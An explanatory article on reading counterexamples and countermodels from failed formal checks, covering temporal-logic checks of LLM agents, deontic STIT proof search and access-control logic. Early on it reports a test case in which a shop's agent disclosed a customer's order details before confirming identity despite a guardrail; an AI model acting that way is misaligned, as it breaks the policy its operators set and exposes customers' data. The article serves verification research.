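# Human-readable counterexamples from failed formal checks of AI systems

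## What a failed formal check produces

Formal verification uses logic to establish whether a system obeys a precisely stated rule. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips, communication protocols and aircraft software. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, to the policies that chatbots have to follow, and to agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. When a check fails, many methods return a counterexample, a specific situation showing that the system can break the rule or that a claim does not follow. *Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Debbi, 2018) quotes Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, the best-known method, on the value of counterexamples: "Some people use model checking just for this feature."

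A counterexample is useful only to someone who can read it, but a computer often produces it as a long list of variable values.

### The check and its possible results

A check needs a description of the system and a rule, both in a language that a computer can process. In model checking, an engineer translates the design into a mathematical model K and the requirement into a formula φ, and a program called a model checker decides whether K satisfies φ (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021, *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation*). K is usually a Kripke structure, which consists of a set of states, an initial state, a relation that fixes which state can follow which, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state.

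Agents commonly have to follow rules about the order of their actions, such as logging in before reading a customer's data, and they sometimes break them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test case in which a customer named Sofia Li asks a shop's agent to take back a digital camera. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. The agent instead immediately fetched and disclosed the order details, even though a guardrail (a second language model that judges the first one's output) was monitoring it.

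In words, the simplified rule is that the agent does not read data until it has logged in. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, it becomes:

¬read W login

The sign ¬ means "not", and W is the operator "weak until". *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (Busard and Pecheur, 2012) defines φ W ψ as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, meaning that either φ holds at every step until ψ occurs, or φ holds forever. The ordinary "until", U, requires ψ to occur at some point. With U, an agent that never logged in and never read anything would break the rule despite doing no harm.

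The check can end in a proof that no run of K contains a premature read, or in a counterexample. It can also end in a timeout, when the program runs out of time or memory, or in "unknown", when a solver (a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true) cannot settle the formulas with its methods. After a timeout or an "unknown", K may or may not have a run that contains a premature read.

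A failed search for a proof refutes a claim only if the method is complete, meaning that it can prove every claim that follows, and the search ended because it had exhausted the possibilities. *A Counterexample to KL1 Completeness and a Complete Disjunctive Calculus* (2026) gives a small example of an incomplete calculus for rules about what one may and must do. In the example, one may do b or d, whoever does b may do c, whoever does d may do c, and whoever does c must do b or d. It follows that one may do c outright. Adding that permission changes none of the outcomes the rules allow, because anyone who ends up having done c must also have done b or d, and could have reached c that way. The older calculus cannot derive this permission, so someone who treated the missing proof as a refutation would wrongly conclude that the permission does not follow from the rules.

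Bounded model checking examines only part of the possible behaviour, typically runs up to a fixed length, so a clean result doesn't rule out failures outside that part. The method is still fast enough to be practical. In *TraceFix* (2026), language models wrote protocols for coordinating several agents on 48 tasks, and the protocols for 37.5% of the tasks failed the first check. With counterexamples guiding the repairs, all 48 passed within four rounds, and every check took less than a minute.

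### One failure as a trace, an assignment and a countermodel

Suppose that the agent takes a customer's request at step 1, and that at each later step it may log in, read the customer's record or wait. Its designer forgot to make reading depend on the log-in. A model checker returns a trace, a sequence of states or actions:

| Step | Action | Log-in so far | State of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
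| 1 | takes the request | none | intact |
| 2 | reads the record | none | broken |

Two steps are enough because nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the premature read. Logicians call a rule that something bad never happens a safety property. If the rule were instead that every request eventually leads to a reading of the record, no finite trace could break it, because the agent might still read the record later. A counterexample to that kind of rule is a finite stem followed by a loop. Here the agent takes the request (the stem) and then repeats a failing log-in forever (the loop).

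Traces can also reveal failures that don't show in the final answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two traces of a tool-using agent that end in the same answer. In one, the agent never made the calls that retrieve the information. That trace violates all three rules being tested, while the complete trace satisfies them.

A solver has no built-in notion of time, so an engineer gives each step its own variables. For two steps of the log-in agent, the formulas are:

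- the agent: ¬login₁ ∧ ¬read₁ ∧ ¬(login₂ ∧ read₂)
- the breach: read₂ ∧ ¬login₁ ∧ ¬login₂

The solver looks for values that make both lines true and returns an assignment: login₁ = false, read₁ = false, login₂ = false, read₂ = true. This is the same trace, written as variable values. If no such values existed, the solver would have shown that no two-step run breaks the rule. An SMT solver also handles numbers, text and other data types, so its assignment can include things like an order number. Kamath and colleagues use an SMT solver while the agent runs. Their system records the trace so far, checks whether adding the proposed action would break the rule, and if so makes the language model choose again. Model checkers for ordinary programs can return assignments too. Debbi works through a short C program that breaks the condition least ≤ most on the inputs 1, 0 and 1. The counterexample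 lists the values the variables take during the run.

A countermodel, by contrast, shows that one statement does not follow from others. Suppose the shop's handbook requires that any session in which an agent reads data also contains a log-in: F read → F login, where F means "at some time". A manager assumes this guarantees that no read comes before the first log-in, or ¬read W login. A structure with two moments shows the mistake: only "read" is true at the first moment, only "login" is true at the second, and the session ends there. The handbook's requirement holds, but the manager's conclusion is false. The fault lies in the handbook, which requires a log-in without specifying when, and not in any agent's behavior, since no agent has run.

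### Two meanings of "model extraction"

The phrase "model extraction" covers two quite different jobs because "model" has several meanings. Logicians use the word for a structure in which given statements are true, and engineers use it for a simplified description of a system. In machine learning, it usually means the trained network itself.

Logicians extract a countermodel from a failed proof. A proof search, using rules such as those of a sequent calculus, starts from the claim and works backwards, splitting it into simpler claims along several branches. If no more rules apply to a branch and it hasn't reached something obviously true, the formulas left on it can describe a countermodel, which is a situation where the original claim is false. For the handbook, the leftover branch would contain a read at the first moment and a log-in at the second.

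A network with billions of parameters is far too large to write out as a Kripke structure, so engineers extract a surrogate model. They observe what the system does, summarise its behaviour in an automaton, a decision tree or a Markov chain (a table of states and the probabilities of moving between them), and check that summary. They extract the surrogate before the check, whereas they read off a countermodel after the check has failed. A surrogate can also misrepresent the system it stands for, while a countermodel concerns only the premises and the conclusion and can be tested directly against them.

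### Where faithfulness can be lost

Faithfulness means that each stage of this process matches the one before it. It fails when the formal rule doesn't match the intention, the checked model doesn't match the system, or the explanation doesn't match the counterexample.

The log-in rule, as written in English, fits two different formulas. An agent that logs in, logs out and then reads the record satisfies ¬read W login. If the designer meant that the agent must be logged in at the moment of reading, the right formula is G(read → loggedin), where G means "always" and logging out makes "loggedin" false. Real policies raise the same difficulty. The shop policy that Kamath and colleagues formalise lets the agent confirm a user's identity by email or by name and zip code, but the formula they print for fetching order details requires a successful look-up by email. An agent that had properly identified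 the customer by name and zip code would violate this formula, taken alone. The formula also requires the customer to own the order, a sensible condition that the quoted policy sentence does not contain.

Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of natural language into formal rules, adds errors of its own. A translation can be grammatically correct but have the wrong meaning, and a proof about the wrong rule gives false assurance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of the models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. One benchmark is a narrow basis for a general error rate, and the survey gives most of the field's main claims its lowest grade of certainty.

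The loss between the system and the checked model usually comes from simplification. Suppose the designer repairs the agent so that it can read only after logging in, and an engineer then builds a surrogate model that merges the states before and after the log-in into a single state, "ready". The model allows reading from "ready" because the agent can read after logging in. The checker therefore reports a run that goes from the request to "ready" to a read with no log-in. This is a spurious counterexample, one that exists in the surrogate model but cannot occur in the real system. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* with a traffic light that runs from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are merged into "go", the simplified light can stay on "go" forever, so the model breaks the rule that red always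 returns, although the real light obeys it.

Their theorem states that, for rules about all possible runs, a proof about the simplified model carries over to the system if the model allows everything the system can do. A failure may not carry over, because the model may also allow things the system can't do. A surrogate learned from observed behaviour can omit things the system does, and then even a proof about it may not hold for the system.

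Replay tests a doubtful counterexample by running the real system in the situation it describes to see whether the breach occurs. *RECEIPT* (2026) combines model checking with replay for a protocol between an agent and the program it operates. Two model checkers explored every interleaving of the modelled steps and returned the shortest counterexample whenever a protective rule was missing. Tests on real processes, with no language model involved, then reproduced four of seven forbidden orders of events without the rule. The other three may still be possible, since timing on a real machine is hard to control. Because language models choose their words partly at random, one harmless replay does not show that a counterexample is spurious. Recorded runs avoid this problem. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), a customer-service agent ended one run with required operations missing, and the stored messages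 and tool replies confirm the whole failed path.

The last loss can occur after the check has finished, when the trace is explained in words. "The agent read the record without logging in" is a fair account of the two-step trace. But if the agent had logged in at step 3, the same sentence would suggest that it never logged in, and a developer might look for a missing log-in instead of a late one. An explanation can also add details that aren't in the trace. If it gives an expired password as the cause and the trace contains no password, the counterexample doesn't support that cause, however plausible it sounds.

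### Why raw counterexamples are hard to read

Kaleeswaran and colleagues, who reviewed 116 publications on explaining counterexamples, note that a counterexample is often long and cryptic. Many of its states, and many of the variables within a state, are unrelated to the error. It also does not mark the source of the fault, so an engineer has to find it by hand.

Counterexamples include irrelevant variables because the checker describes a complete situation. This causes a problem for *CIll* (2026), a system that uses language models to help verify hardware designs. The traces typically give a value for every signal in the circuit, which can be more text than a language model can take in. The system therefore shortens the trace first and lets the language model request individual signals.

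Some values are also arbitrary. If the log-in agent's model includes an order number, the solver has to pick one even when the breach does not depend on it. If it picks 0, a reader may reasonably suspect that the error concerns orders numbered 0, and nothing in the assignment shows otherwise.

The counterexample is also one of many. The faulty agent can take the request and read immediately, or wait once or a hundred times before reading, and each of these is a separate trace with the same fault. Vick, Kang and Tripakis (2021) point out in *Counterexample Classification* that a rule may have too many counterexamples to list, most of them redundant, while a few reveal a different type of violation. They propose sorting the counterexamples into classes and showing those to the user. Someone who sees a single trace cannot tell whether it represents all the failures or only the first one the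 search found.

For some rules, a single trace isn't enough to explain even one failure. Busard and Pecheur imagine that Alice picks a number between 10 and 100, and Bob has to find out whether it is prime by asking up to three questions about what divides it. The rule is that Bob always ends up knowing. In their counterexample, the number is 19, Bob asks about 2, 3 and 5, and Alice answers no each time. The trace doesn't show why Bob still doesn't know whether the number is prime. To see why, the reader needs another number that fits the same answers, such as 49, which is not prime.

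### What a counterexample ought to be

*Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Clarke, Jha and colleagues, 2002) proposed branching counterexamples for rules that a single run cannot refute. Consider the rule that either no run of the agent ever reads data, or every run eventually logs in. Refuting it takes two runs, one that reads data and one that never logs in, and a tree can contain both.

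They also made three demands of any class of counterexamples. Meolic, Fantechi and Gnesi (2004), in *Witness and Counterexample Automata for ACTL*, restate them as follows:

- Completeness: some counterexample in the class can explain every reason for failure that matters to the application.
- Intelligibility: the counterexamples are specific enough for their purpose, for example simple enough for engineers to analyse.
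- Effectiveness: there are workable algorithms for generating and handling them.

These demands conflict. As Meolic and colleagues note, the whole system always counts as a counterexample to a rule that it breaks, but presenting it would explain nothing, even though it is complete. Branching counterexamples cover more rules than single traces do, but in the worst case their size grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Busard and Pecheur built a graphical browser to make theirs manageable. Failures are even harder to explain in systems that involve chance. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) proves that neither sets of runs nor trees can explain every failure in models that combine choice with probability. It instead uses a small model of the same kind that still breaks the rule. Finding the smallest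 such model is computationally intractable in general, but a fast algorithm can find one that would no longer break the rule if any part were removed.

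## An agent's duties: reading a countermodel off a failed proof

Deontic logic studies reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) describes a procedure that takes a claim about an agent's duties and returns either a proof or a countermodel, in which the premises are true but the claimed duty is absent. In the main example, Yara has borrowed a hammer from her friend Kai and promised to return it before noon. If she walks to Kai's place, she will arrive in time. The question is whether it follows that she has a duty to walk.

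It does not, and most people can see why without a computer. The example is useful because it is small enough for a reader to follow every step from the premises to the countermodel, and then check what the countermodel establishes.

### Choices, duties and possible worlds

STIT stands for "seeing to it that". The logic describes a single moment at which one or more agents make a choice. A model contains possible worlds, each one a way things could turn out. Each choice open to an agent is a group of these worlds. By choosing, the agent narrows the outcome to one group, but usually cannot pick a single world within it, because the outcome also depends on what other agents do.

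The logic has three main operators:

| Formula | Reading | True at a world when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| □φ | φ is settled | φ is true at every world |
| [i]φ | agent i sees to it that φ | φ is true throughout the choice that i makes at that world |
| ⊗ᵢφ | agent i ought to see to it that φ | φ is true at every world that is ideal for i |

Each of these operators has a weaker dual, which requires φ to hold in at least one suitable world instead of all of them. ◇φ means that φ is possible, ⟨i⟩φ that φ may result from i's choice, and ⊖ᵢφ that i is permitted to see to it that φ.

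In every model, each agent's choices divide the worlds without overlap. Agents are independent, so any combination of choices they make fits at least one world. Each agent has at least one ideal world, and if one world in a choice is ideal for the agent, so is every other world in that choice. An optional condition allows each agent at most k choices.

Lyon and van Berkel illustrate this with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other. Each can keep left or keep right, which gives four worlds, and they collide in the two worlds where one keeps left and the other right. British traffic law makes keeping left ideal for both, so Jade ought to keep left. But she has no duty in this model to avoid a collision, because one of her ideal worlds is the one where she keeps left, Kai keeps right and they crash. She can't prevent that on her own, but no collision occurs if both do their duty.

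The philosopher John Horty developed this account of obligation in 2001. He derived duties by comparing how good the outcomes of different choices are. Van Berkel and Lyon showed in earlier work that outcomes don't need numerical values, because marking some worlds as ideal gives the same logic. This makes proof search much simpler, but it also leaves the reason a world is ideal out of the model.

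### Searching backwards for a proof

Gerhard Gentzen introduced the sequent calculus in the 1930s. A sequent such as A, B ⇒ C, D means that if A and B both hold, then C or D holds. Lyon and van Berkel use a labelled version, in which letters such as w and u stand for worlds. The left side lists facts about the structure, for instance that w and u belong to the same choice of Yara's, or that u is ideal for her. The right side lists labelled formulas such as w: f, which means "f at w". The sequent means that in any structure where all the facts on the left hold, at least one formula on the right is true at its world.

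A proof search starts with the formula in question at a single label w and applies the rules of the calculus in reverse. The right side can be read as a list of formulas to make false. If the search succeeds, it has found a countermodel. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the formula cannot be false, and the failed attempts together form a proof.

Before the search starts, the formulas are rewritten so that "not" applies only to basic statements. "Not settled that φ", for example, becomes "possible that not φ". After that, one rule for each kind of formula is enough:

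| To make this false at w | the search does this |
| --- | --- |
| φ ∨ ψ | makes both φ and ψ false at w |
| φ ∧ ψ | branches, making φ false at w on one branch and ψ on the other |
| □φ | creates a new world where φ is false |
| ◇φ | makes φ false at every world |
| [i]φ | creates a new world, in the same choice of agent i, where φ is false |
| ⟨i⟩φ | makes φ false at every world in the same choice of agent i |
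| ⊗ᵢφ | creates a new world, ideal for i, where φ is false |
| ⊖ᵢφ | makes φ false at every world that is ideal for i |

Further rules enforce the conditions on models. One adds an ideal world for an agent who has none. Another marks every world in a choice as ideal if one of them is. A third adds a world to any combination of different agents' choices that has none. If each agent has at most k choices, any k + 1 worlds must include two that belong to the same choice, so the search branches over all k(k + 1)/2 possible pairs.

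A branch closes when a formula and its negation both appear on the right at the same world, since one of them has to be true there. When all branches close, the search has found a proof.

The rules are also invertible, which means that if the sequent a rule is applied to is provable, so are all the sequents it produces. No step can ruin a search that would otherwise have succeeded, so the program can apply the rules in any order and never has to go back and try a different one. Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm first completes the structure, then deals with formulas at existing worlds, and creates new worlds last. Invertibility also means that if even one branch cannot close, the original formula is refuted.

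### Making sure that the search ends

The search can stop on an open branch once the branch is saturated, meaning that no rule can add anything new. Every false disjunction already has both its parts on the list, every false "ought" already has an ideal world where its content is false, and so on. Lyon and van Berkel call such a sequent stable, and their algorithm returns "false" as soon as it reaches one.

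Some branches never become saturated by themselves. Lyon and van Berkel give the example of ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, meaning that agent 1 can see to p or agent 2 can see to q, where each agent has at most two choices. A single world where p and q are both false refutes this formula, but the search does not look for the smallest countermodel. To make the formula false, it has to make [1]p and [2]q false at every world. Making [1]p false at the starting world creates a new world a where p is false. Making [2]q false at a creates a world b where q is false. Making [1]p false at b creates a world c where p is false, and the search continues like this forever.

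Loop-checking solves this problem. The algorithm keeps a tree recording which world gave rise to which. If a world has the same formulas on the list as one of its ancestors, and is ideal for the same agents, the ancestor blocks it and the search does not develop it further. In the example, c repeats a, so the path ends at c. Worlds created for □ and ⊗ are sure to appear in the countermodel, because their only ancestor in the tree is the starting world, which cannot block anything.

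This check is enough to prove that the algorithm always terminates. Only parts of the original formula can appear on the list, and there are finitely many of them, so a world can carry only finitely many different combinations. Any long enough path has to repeat one. Lyon and van Berkel point out that a similar procedure for STIT without duties, published by Negri and Pavlović in 2020, has no such check and can run forever on this example. They conjecture that a modified version of their check would fix it.

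### From the last sequent to a countermodel

A stable sequent translates directly into a structure, which Lyon and van Berkel call a stability model:

- Its worlds are the labels that no ancestor has blocked.
- Two worlds belong to the same choice if the left side of the sequent links them. A link to a blocked world goes to the ancestor that blocked it instead, and the construction then adds any links needed to make each choice a complete group.
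- The ideal worlds are those that the left side marks as ideal.
- A basic statement p is true at a world exactly when ¬p is on the right side at that world. Everywhere else it is false.

In this structure, every formula on the right side is false at its own world. If a basic statement p is on the right, ¬p cannot also be on the right at that world, because the branch is open, so the last clause makes p false. If ¬p is on the right, the same clause makes p true and so ¬p false. For longer formulas, the result follows from their parts. If φ ∨ ψ is on the right, so are φ and ψ, and since both are false, φ ∨ ψ is false. If ⊗ᵢφ is on the right, saturation guarantees an ideal world where φ is on the right. Since φ is false there, it is not true at every ideal world, and the "ought" is false. The same reasoning works for [i]φ, even when the world that makes φ false is blocked, because the ancestor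 that replaces it has the same formulas. The formula the search started from is still on the right at w, so it is false at w.

By the correctness theorem, a formula has a proof if the algorithm answers "true" and a finite countermodel if it answers "false". By the termination theorem, the algorithm always gives one of these answers. A failed search therefore refutes the claim, whereas failing to find a proof in the incomplete KL1 calculus did not.

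Proofs of such theorems have contained errors. Lyon (2026), in *Loop-Checking and Counter-Model Extraction for Intuitionistic Tense Logics via Nested Sequents*, mentions one in a 1986 proof that certain logics of time always have finite countermodels, and another in a 2023 proof that the logic IS4 is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can settle every formula in it. Countermodels offer some protection against such errors because anyone can test one directly without trusting the search that produced it.

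### Must Yara walk?

Let n stand for "Yara arrives at Kai's place before noon" and f for "Yara goes on foot". Yara is the only agent, so ⊗ needs no subscript. Lyon and van Berkel use four premises:

- ⊗n: Yara ought to see to it that she arrives before noon.
- ◇[y]¬n: she is able to see to it that she does not.
- ◇[y]f: she is able to choose to walk.
- □(f → n): it is settled that if she walks, she arrives before noon.

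The question is whether ⊗f follows. To make "the premises imply ⊗f" false, the search has to make five formulas false at the starting world w. Four of them are the negated premises, ⊖¬n, □⟨y⟩n, □⟨y⟩¬f and ◇(f ∧ ¬n), and the fifth is ⊗f itself. It can proceed as follows:

1. Making ◇(f ∧ ¬n) false means that f ∧ ¬n must be false at every world. At w the search branches, and the branch that Lyon and van Berkel print makes f false there.
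2. Making □⟨y⟩n false creates a world u where n is false. Since f ∧ ¬n must also be false at u, and ¬n is true there, f has to be false.
3. Making □⟨y⟩¬f false creates a world v where f is true. Now f ∧ ¬n can only be false if n is true.
4. Making ⊗f false creates an ideal world z where f is false. Making ⊖¬n false means that ¬n is false at every ideal world, so n is true at z. This already satisfies the requirement that f ∧ ¬n be false.

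No rule has anything left to add, and no contradiction has appeared. The independence condition plays no role with a single agent. The countermodel has four worlds, each of which is a separate choice for Yara:

| World | Arrives before noon (n) | Walks (f) | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w | no | no | no |
| u | no | no | no |
| v | yes | yes | no |
| z | yes | no | yes |

All the premises are true in this countermodel. The only ideal world is z, where Yara arrives before noon, so ⊗n is true. She can choose u and not arrive before noon, which makes ◇[y]¬n true, and she can choose v and walk, which makes ◇[y]f true. The only world where she walks is v, and she arrives before noon there, so □(f → n) is true. But ⊗f is false, because she does not walk at z.

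The table differs in one place from the values that Lyon and van Berkel print, which make n true at w as well as at v and z. By their own definition, n is true only where ¬n is on the right side of the stable sequent, and their sequent has ¬n at v and z but not at w. The difference does not affect the result, because neither the premises nor the conclusion depends on whether Yara would be on time at w. The only premise that could be affected is □(f → n), and it holds at w anyway because she does not walk there.

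It does affect how the countermodel reads. With the printed values, w and z look the same, since Yara arrives on time without walking in both, yet only z is ideal. A reader may well wonder what is wrong with w and will find no answer in the story, because w is just the label from which the search started. With the values that follow from the definition, w is a copy of u. Either way, the model would still refute the claim without w. It needs at least three worlds, because the premises and the missing duty require one where Yara is late, one where she walks, and an ideal one where she is on time without walking.

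Suppose walking is also the only way to arrive before noon. This adds the premise □(n → f), which is false in the countermodel because at z Yara arrives without walking. With this premise, the search produces a proof. Making ⊗f false again creates an ideal world where f is false, and ⊗n again makes n true there. The new premise requires n ∧ ¬f to be false at every world, so the proof branches, with n false at the ideal world on one branch and ¬f false there on the other. But n is true there, and so is ¬f, because f is false. Both branches close, and Yara has a duty to walk. In ordinary words, she arrives before noon in every ideal world, and she can only do that by walking, so she walks in every ideal world.

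Lyon and van Berkel's printed derivation is longer because it also branches at w and then repeats the same argument on each side. They acknowledge that their algorithm does not always find the shortest proof. They also note that this proof does not use the premise "walking suffices", and suggest that future versions could leave such irrelevant premises out of the explanation.

### What the countermodel shows about Yara

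Lyon and van Berkel explain world z by saying that Yara can keep her promise without walking, and add that "perhaps she can take the bus". The model contains no bus, only the statements n and f, and z is distinguished only by n being true and f being false. The bus is a helpful illustration, but a system that presented it to a user as part of the result would be inventing a fact. A faithful explanation would say that the premises don't rule out Yara arriving on time by some other means, in which case she would have kept her promise without walking.

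They also write that the countermodel shows that Yara has no obligation to walk, but it shows only that the four premises don't give her one. Their conclusion follows only if the premises contain everything relevant. If Kai's street is closed to traffic and the premises leave that out, she may have to walk after all.

A countermodel can also contain duties that nobody intended. World z is the only ideal world, and Yara does not walk there, so in this model she ought *not* to walk. That duty doesn't follow from the premises either, since walking would keep her promise. It appears because the search creates only the ideal worlds it needs to refute the claim, and one was enough. If v were also ideal, all four premises would still be true and ⊗f would still be false, but the duty not to walk would disappear. Someone who reads the countermodel as a description of Yara's situation would form a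 false belief about what she should do. It is safer to read it as one of many situations that fit the premises, and to report only the difference between the premises and the claim.

People wrote the premises by hand and no program made Yara's choice, so there is no running AI system whose behavior could be replayed. The only way to test whether z is a real possibility is to ask someone who knows how people get to Kai's house.

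### When a failed proof means that a choice is allowed

Lyon and van Berkel call the question about walking "duty checking". They apply the same algorithm to "compliance checking", which determines whether a choice an agent is considering would break any of its duties.

To check whether a choice complies with an agent's duties, Lyon and van Berkel look for a duty to the contrary. Checking that the choice is consistent with the duties isn't enough, because Jade can have a duty to keep left and break it by keeping right without any contradiction. Suppose Yara is thinking of taking the car. The premises are that she ought to arrive before noon, and that she can walk and can drive. The algorithm tries to prove ⊗¬car, a duty not to take the car. It fails, so taking the car complies with her duties.

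Here the checker answers "complies" when a proof fails, so missing information is dangerous. The premises don't include how long the drive takes. Suppose roadworks would make Yara late if she drove, which adds the premise □(car → ¬n). She is on time in every ideal world, so she does not drive in any of them, and the duty not to take the car is now provable. The earlier answer was correct for the premises given, but it would have wrongly reassured her. In this logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, so new facts can change "complies" to "does not comply" but not the reverse. An organisation that gives such a checker an incomplete list of facts will therefore make the error of approving actions it should reject.

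The result is also weaker than a permission. Lyon and van Berkel write that compliant behaviour is permissible, but failing to prove that Yara must not drive does not prove that she may. The premises leave open whether any ideal world includes the car. A cautious system could require a proof of ⊖car, an explicit permission, but it would then reject many harmless choices that the rules do not mention.

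Lyon and van Berkel's construction would produce a countermodel for the car example, though they do not print one. It would contain an ideal world in which Yara takes the car and arrives before noon. The countermodel would be more useful to her than the word "complies" because it shows the assumption on which the answer depends. Anyone who has heard about the roadworks can see that this ideal world cannot occur and that the premises need another fact.

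Their third task, joint fulfilment checking, asks whether an agent can still carry out all its duties. Yara has also promised her friend Lisa to pick up a package from the post office, which closes at noon, and she cannot keep both promises. The algorithm proves that these premises contradict each other. At an ideal world she keeps both promises, and she does so at every world in the choice that contains it. She therefore sees to both, which the facts exclude. If she could keep both, the proof search would fail and the countermodel would contain a choice in which she does.

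The proof also shows that the logic cannot represent conflicting duties for an agent, because it requires every agent to have at least one ideal choice. Two incompatible promises make the premises inconsistent, and anything follows from inconsistent premises, including that Yara must walk and that she must not. Lyon and van Berkel therefore assume consistent premises in the first two tasks and note that the algorithm can test for consistency beforehand. They leave to future work the conditional duties that tell an agent what to do after it has broken a rule.

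The logic also describes only a single moment, so "before noon" is part of the statement n. It cannot express that a log-in must come before the first reading of a customer's data. Some extensions add time, but for several of them nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every formula.

### Running time, software and readers

Lyon and van Berkel prove that their algorithm ends, but not how long it takes. They cite a 2008 result by Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard that, for STIT without duties, the problem is NP-complete with one agent, as are many scheduling and packing problems. With several agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, which means that no method can be fast on every input. The logic with duties contains the one without them, so it is at least as hard. The hammer example is tiny, so it provides little evidence of how the method would perform on a rulebook of several hundred clauses and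 a dozen agents.

They do not report an implementation either, and they call writing and evaluating one an important next step. A program that followed the 2024 definition would not have listed n as true at w. In an earlier attempt at automation, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello (2005) encoded Horty's logic in the proof system Athena, which could check proofs but had no search procedure guaranteed to end. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) wrote a model checker for a related logic, but it needs a complete model as input. Lyon and van Berkel's *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) had already presented proof search with automatic countermodel extraction for a class of STIT logics, and the 2024 algorithm extends this to duties.

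Lyon and van Berkel say that their proofs and countermodels are explanations for experts, and that informal arguments that skip steps may serve laypeople better. They report no tests with either group.

### The same method in other logics

The method of reading countermodels off failed proofs predates its application to duties. In *On the duality of proofs and countermodels in labelled sequent calculi*, Negri describes a general way to turn the definition of truth at a world, and the conditions on how worlds relate, into invertible sequent rules. The last sequent of a failed search then gives a countermodel directly. She was motivated by a problem with the usual completeness proofs in logic, which guarantee a countermodel for every unprovable formula but build it from huge abstract sets of formulas that look nothing like what a mathematician would call a counterexample. Other researchers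 had developed refutation calculi, whose derivations establish that a formula is *not* provable, but these were separate from the ordinary proof rules and did not share a single search with them.

A failed search in Negri's calculi can be infinite, and she lists several ways to obtain a finite countermodel. One is to look only for proofs without redundant steps. Another is to cut off infinite branches when they start to repeat, much like Lyon and van Berkel's blocking. A third is to translate the formula into a logic whose rules force models to be finite. Researchers have since applied the approach to many logics, including some for access control, where a countermodel can show why a system refused a request.

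Lyon (2026) studies six intuitionistic logics of time, in which not all the rules are invertible. In intuitionistic logic, "if p then q" is a claim about all later states of knowledge as well as the present one. Some rules for such formulas lose information when the search applies them backwards, so a wrong step can keep the search from finding a proof, and one failed branch is no longer enough to refute the formula. The algorithm therefore records all the possible attempts in what Lyon calls a computation tree. It prunes the tree down to a proof if one attempt succeeds, and combines the failures into a countermodel if all of them fail.

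One of Lyon's examples is □(p → q) ∨ (r → s), where □ now means "always in the future". One failed attempt provides a place where p is true and q is not, and another provides a later state of knowledge where r is true and s is not. The countermodel needs both and has six worlds, even though the formula has only four basic statements. Loop-checking is also harder, because the program has to compare whole trees of formulas instead of single worlds. In the worst case, the running time grows faster than exponentially. The method does give a correct proof that these logics always have finite countermodels, replacing the faulty one from 1986. Whether IS4 and the related logic IK4 are decidable remains open.

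*A proof-search procedure for Kuznetsov-Muravitski Logic*, by Ferrari, Fiorentini and Giardini (June 2026), presents a method that avoids loop-checking. It works for an intuitionistic logic that mathematicians use to study provability. Its sequents carry a mark that temporarily forbids certain rules, and every backward step reduces a measure of the sequent that cannot decrease forever, so the search always ends. The method also uses a refutation calculus, but this one exactly mirrors the proof calculus. When the search for a proof fails, it produces a derivation in the refutation calculus, and the method extracts the countermodel from that derivation. In the paper's worked example, the countermodel has five worlds, a root with two branches of two worlds each, and each branch refutes one half of a disjunction. Unlike the method for duties, this one has a working implementation, a Java program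 that searches for proofs and extracts countermodels.

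## Permission rules: why a request was refused or allowed

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides who may do what, such as delete a file or issue a refund. Its set of rules, called a policy, can wrongly refuse a request or wrongly allow one.

Some systems express their policy as a set of logical formulas and grant a request only if they can prove from those formulas that it is authorised. When the proof fails and the request is refused, Genovese, Garg and Rispoli (2012), in *Labeled Sequent Calculi for Access Control Logics*, extract a countermodel from the failed proof as evidence for the refusal, much as Lyon and van Berkel do for duties. They also adapt the proof search to saturation, which lists everything that a policy implies, and to abduction, which finds the extra credentials, such as a signed statement from an administrator, that would permit the request.

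### One request, three answers

The logic has two expressions of its own. "A says φ" means that A supports the statement φ, and "A speaks for B" means that B counts as supporting whatever A says. The example policy concerns a single file, with "delete" short for "the file should be deleted":

1. (admin says delete) → delete
2. admin says ((Bob says delete) → delete)
3. Alice speaks for Bob

In words, the administrator can order the deletion and trusts Bob to decide on it, and Alice can act for Bob.

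Suppose a program asks to delete the file and attaches no statement from anyone. The search looks for a case where all three rules are true and "delete" is false. Every branch of the search ends in a contradiction except one, which gives a countermodel with three worlds, or possible states of knowledge, called x, y and z. Each person has links from some worlds to others, and "A says φ" is true at a world if φ is true at every world A's links lead to from there. The administrator's link runs from x to y, and Bob's and Alice's links run from both x and y to z. "Delete" is false at all three worlds, so nobody says it at x, and the administrator's trust in Bob never takes effect. All three rules are still true at x, where "delete" is false.

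This proves that the refusal was correct, but it explains little. Nothing on a file server corresponds to y or z, and Genovese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows of an interesting connection between such models and real access control systems. The countermodel is also larger than necessary, because a single world is enough if everyone's links lead back to it and "delete" is false there. In ordinary words, nobody with the authority to delete the file has asked to delete it, which the requester probably already knows.

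Abduction starts from the same open branch. "Delete" is on the list of statements to make false at x, y and z, and for each of these worlds the procedure works out what someone could add at x to contradict the list. For x it is "delete" itself. The administrator's link leads to y, so "admin says delete" would make "delete" true there. Bob's and Alice's links lead to z, so a statement from either of them would also do. The answer is:

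delete ∨ (admin says delete) ∨ (Bob says delete) ∨ (Alice says delete)

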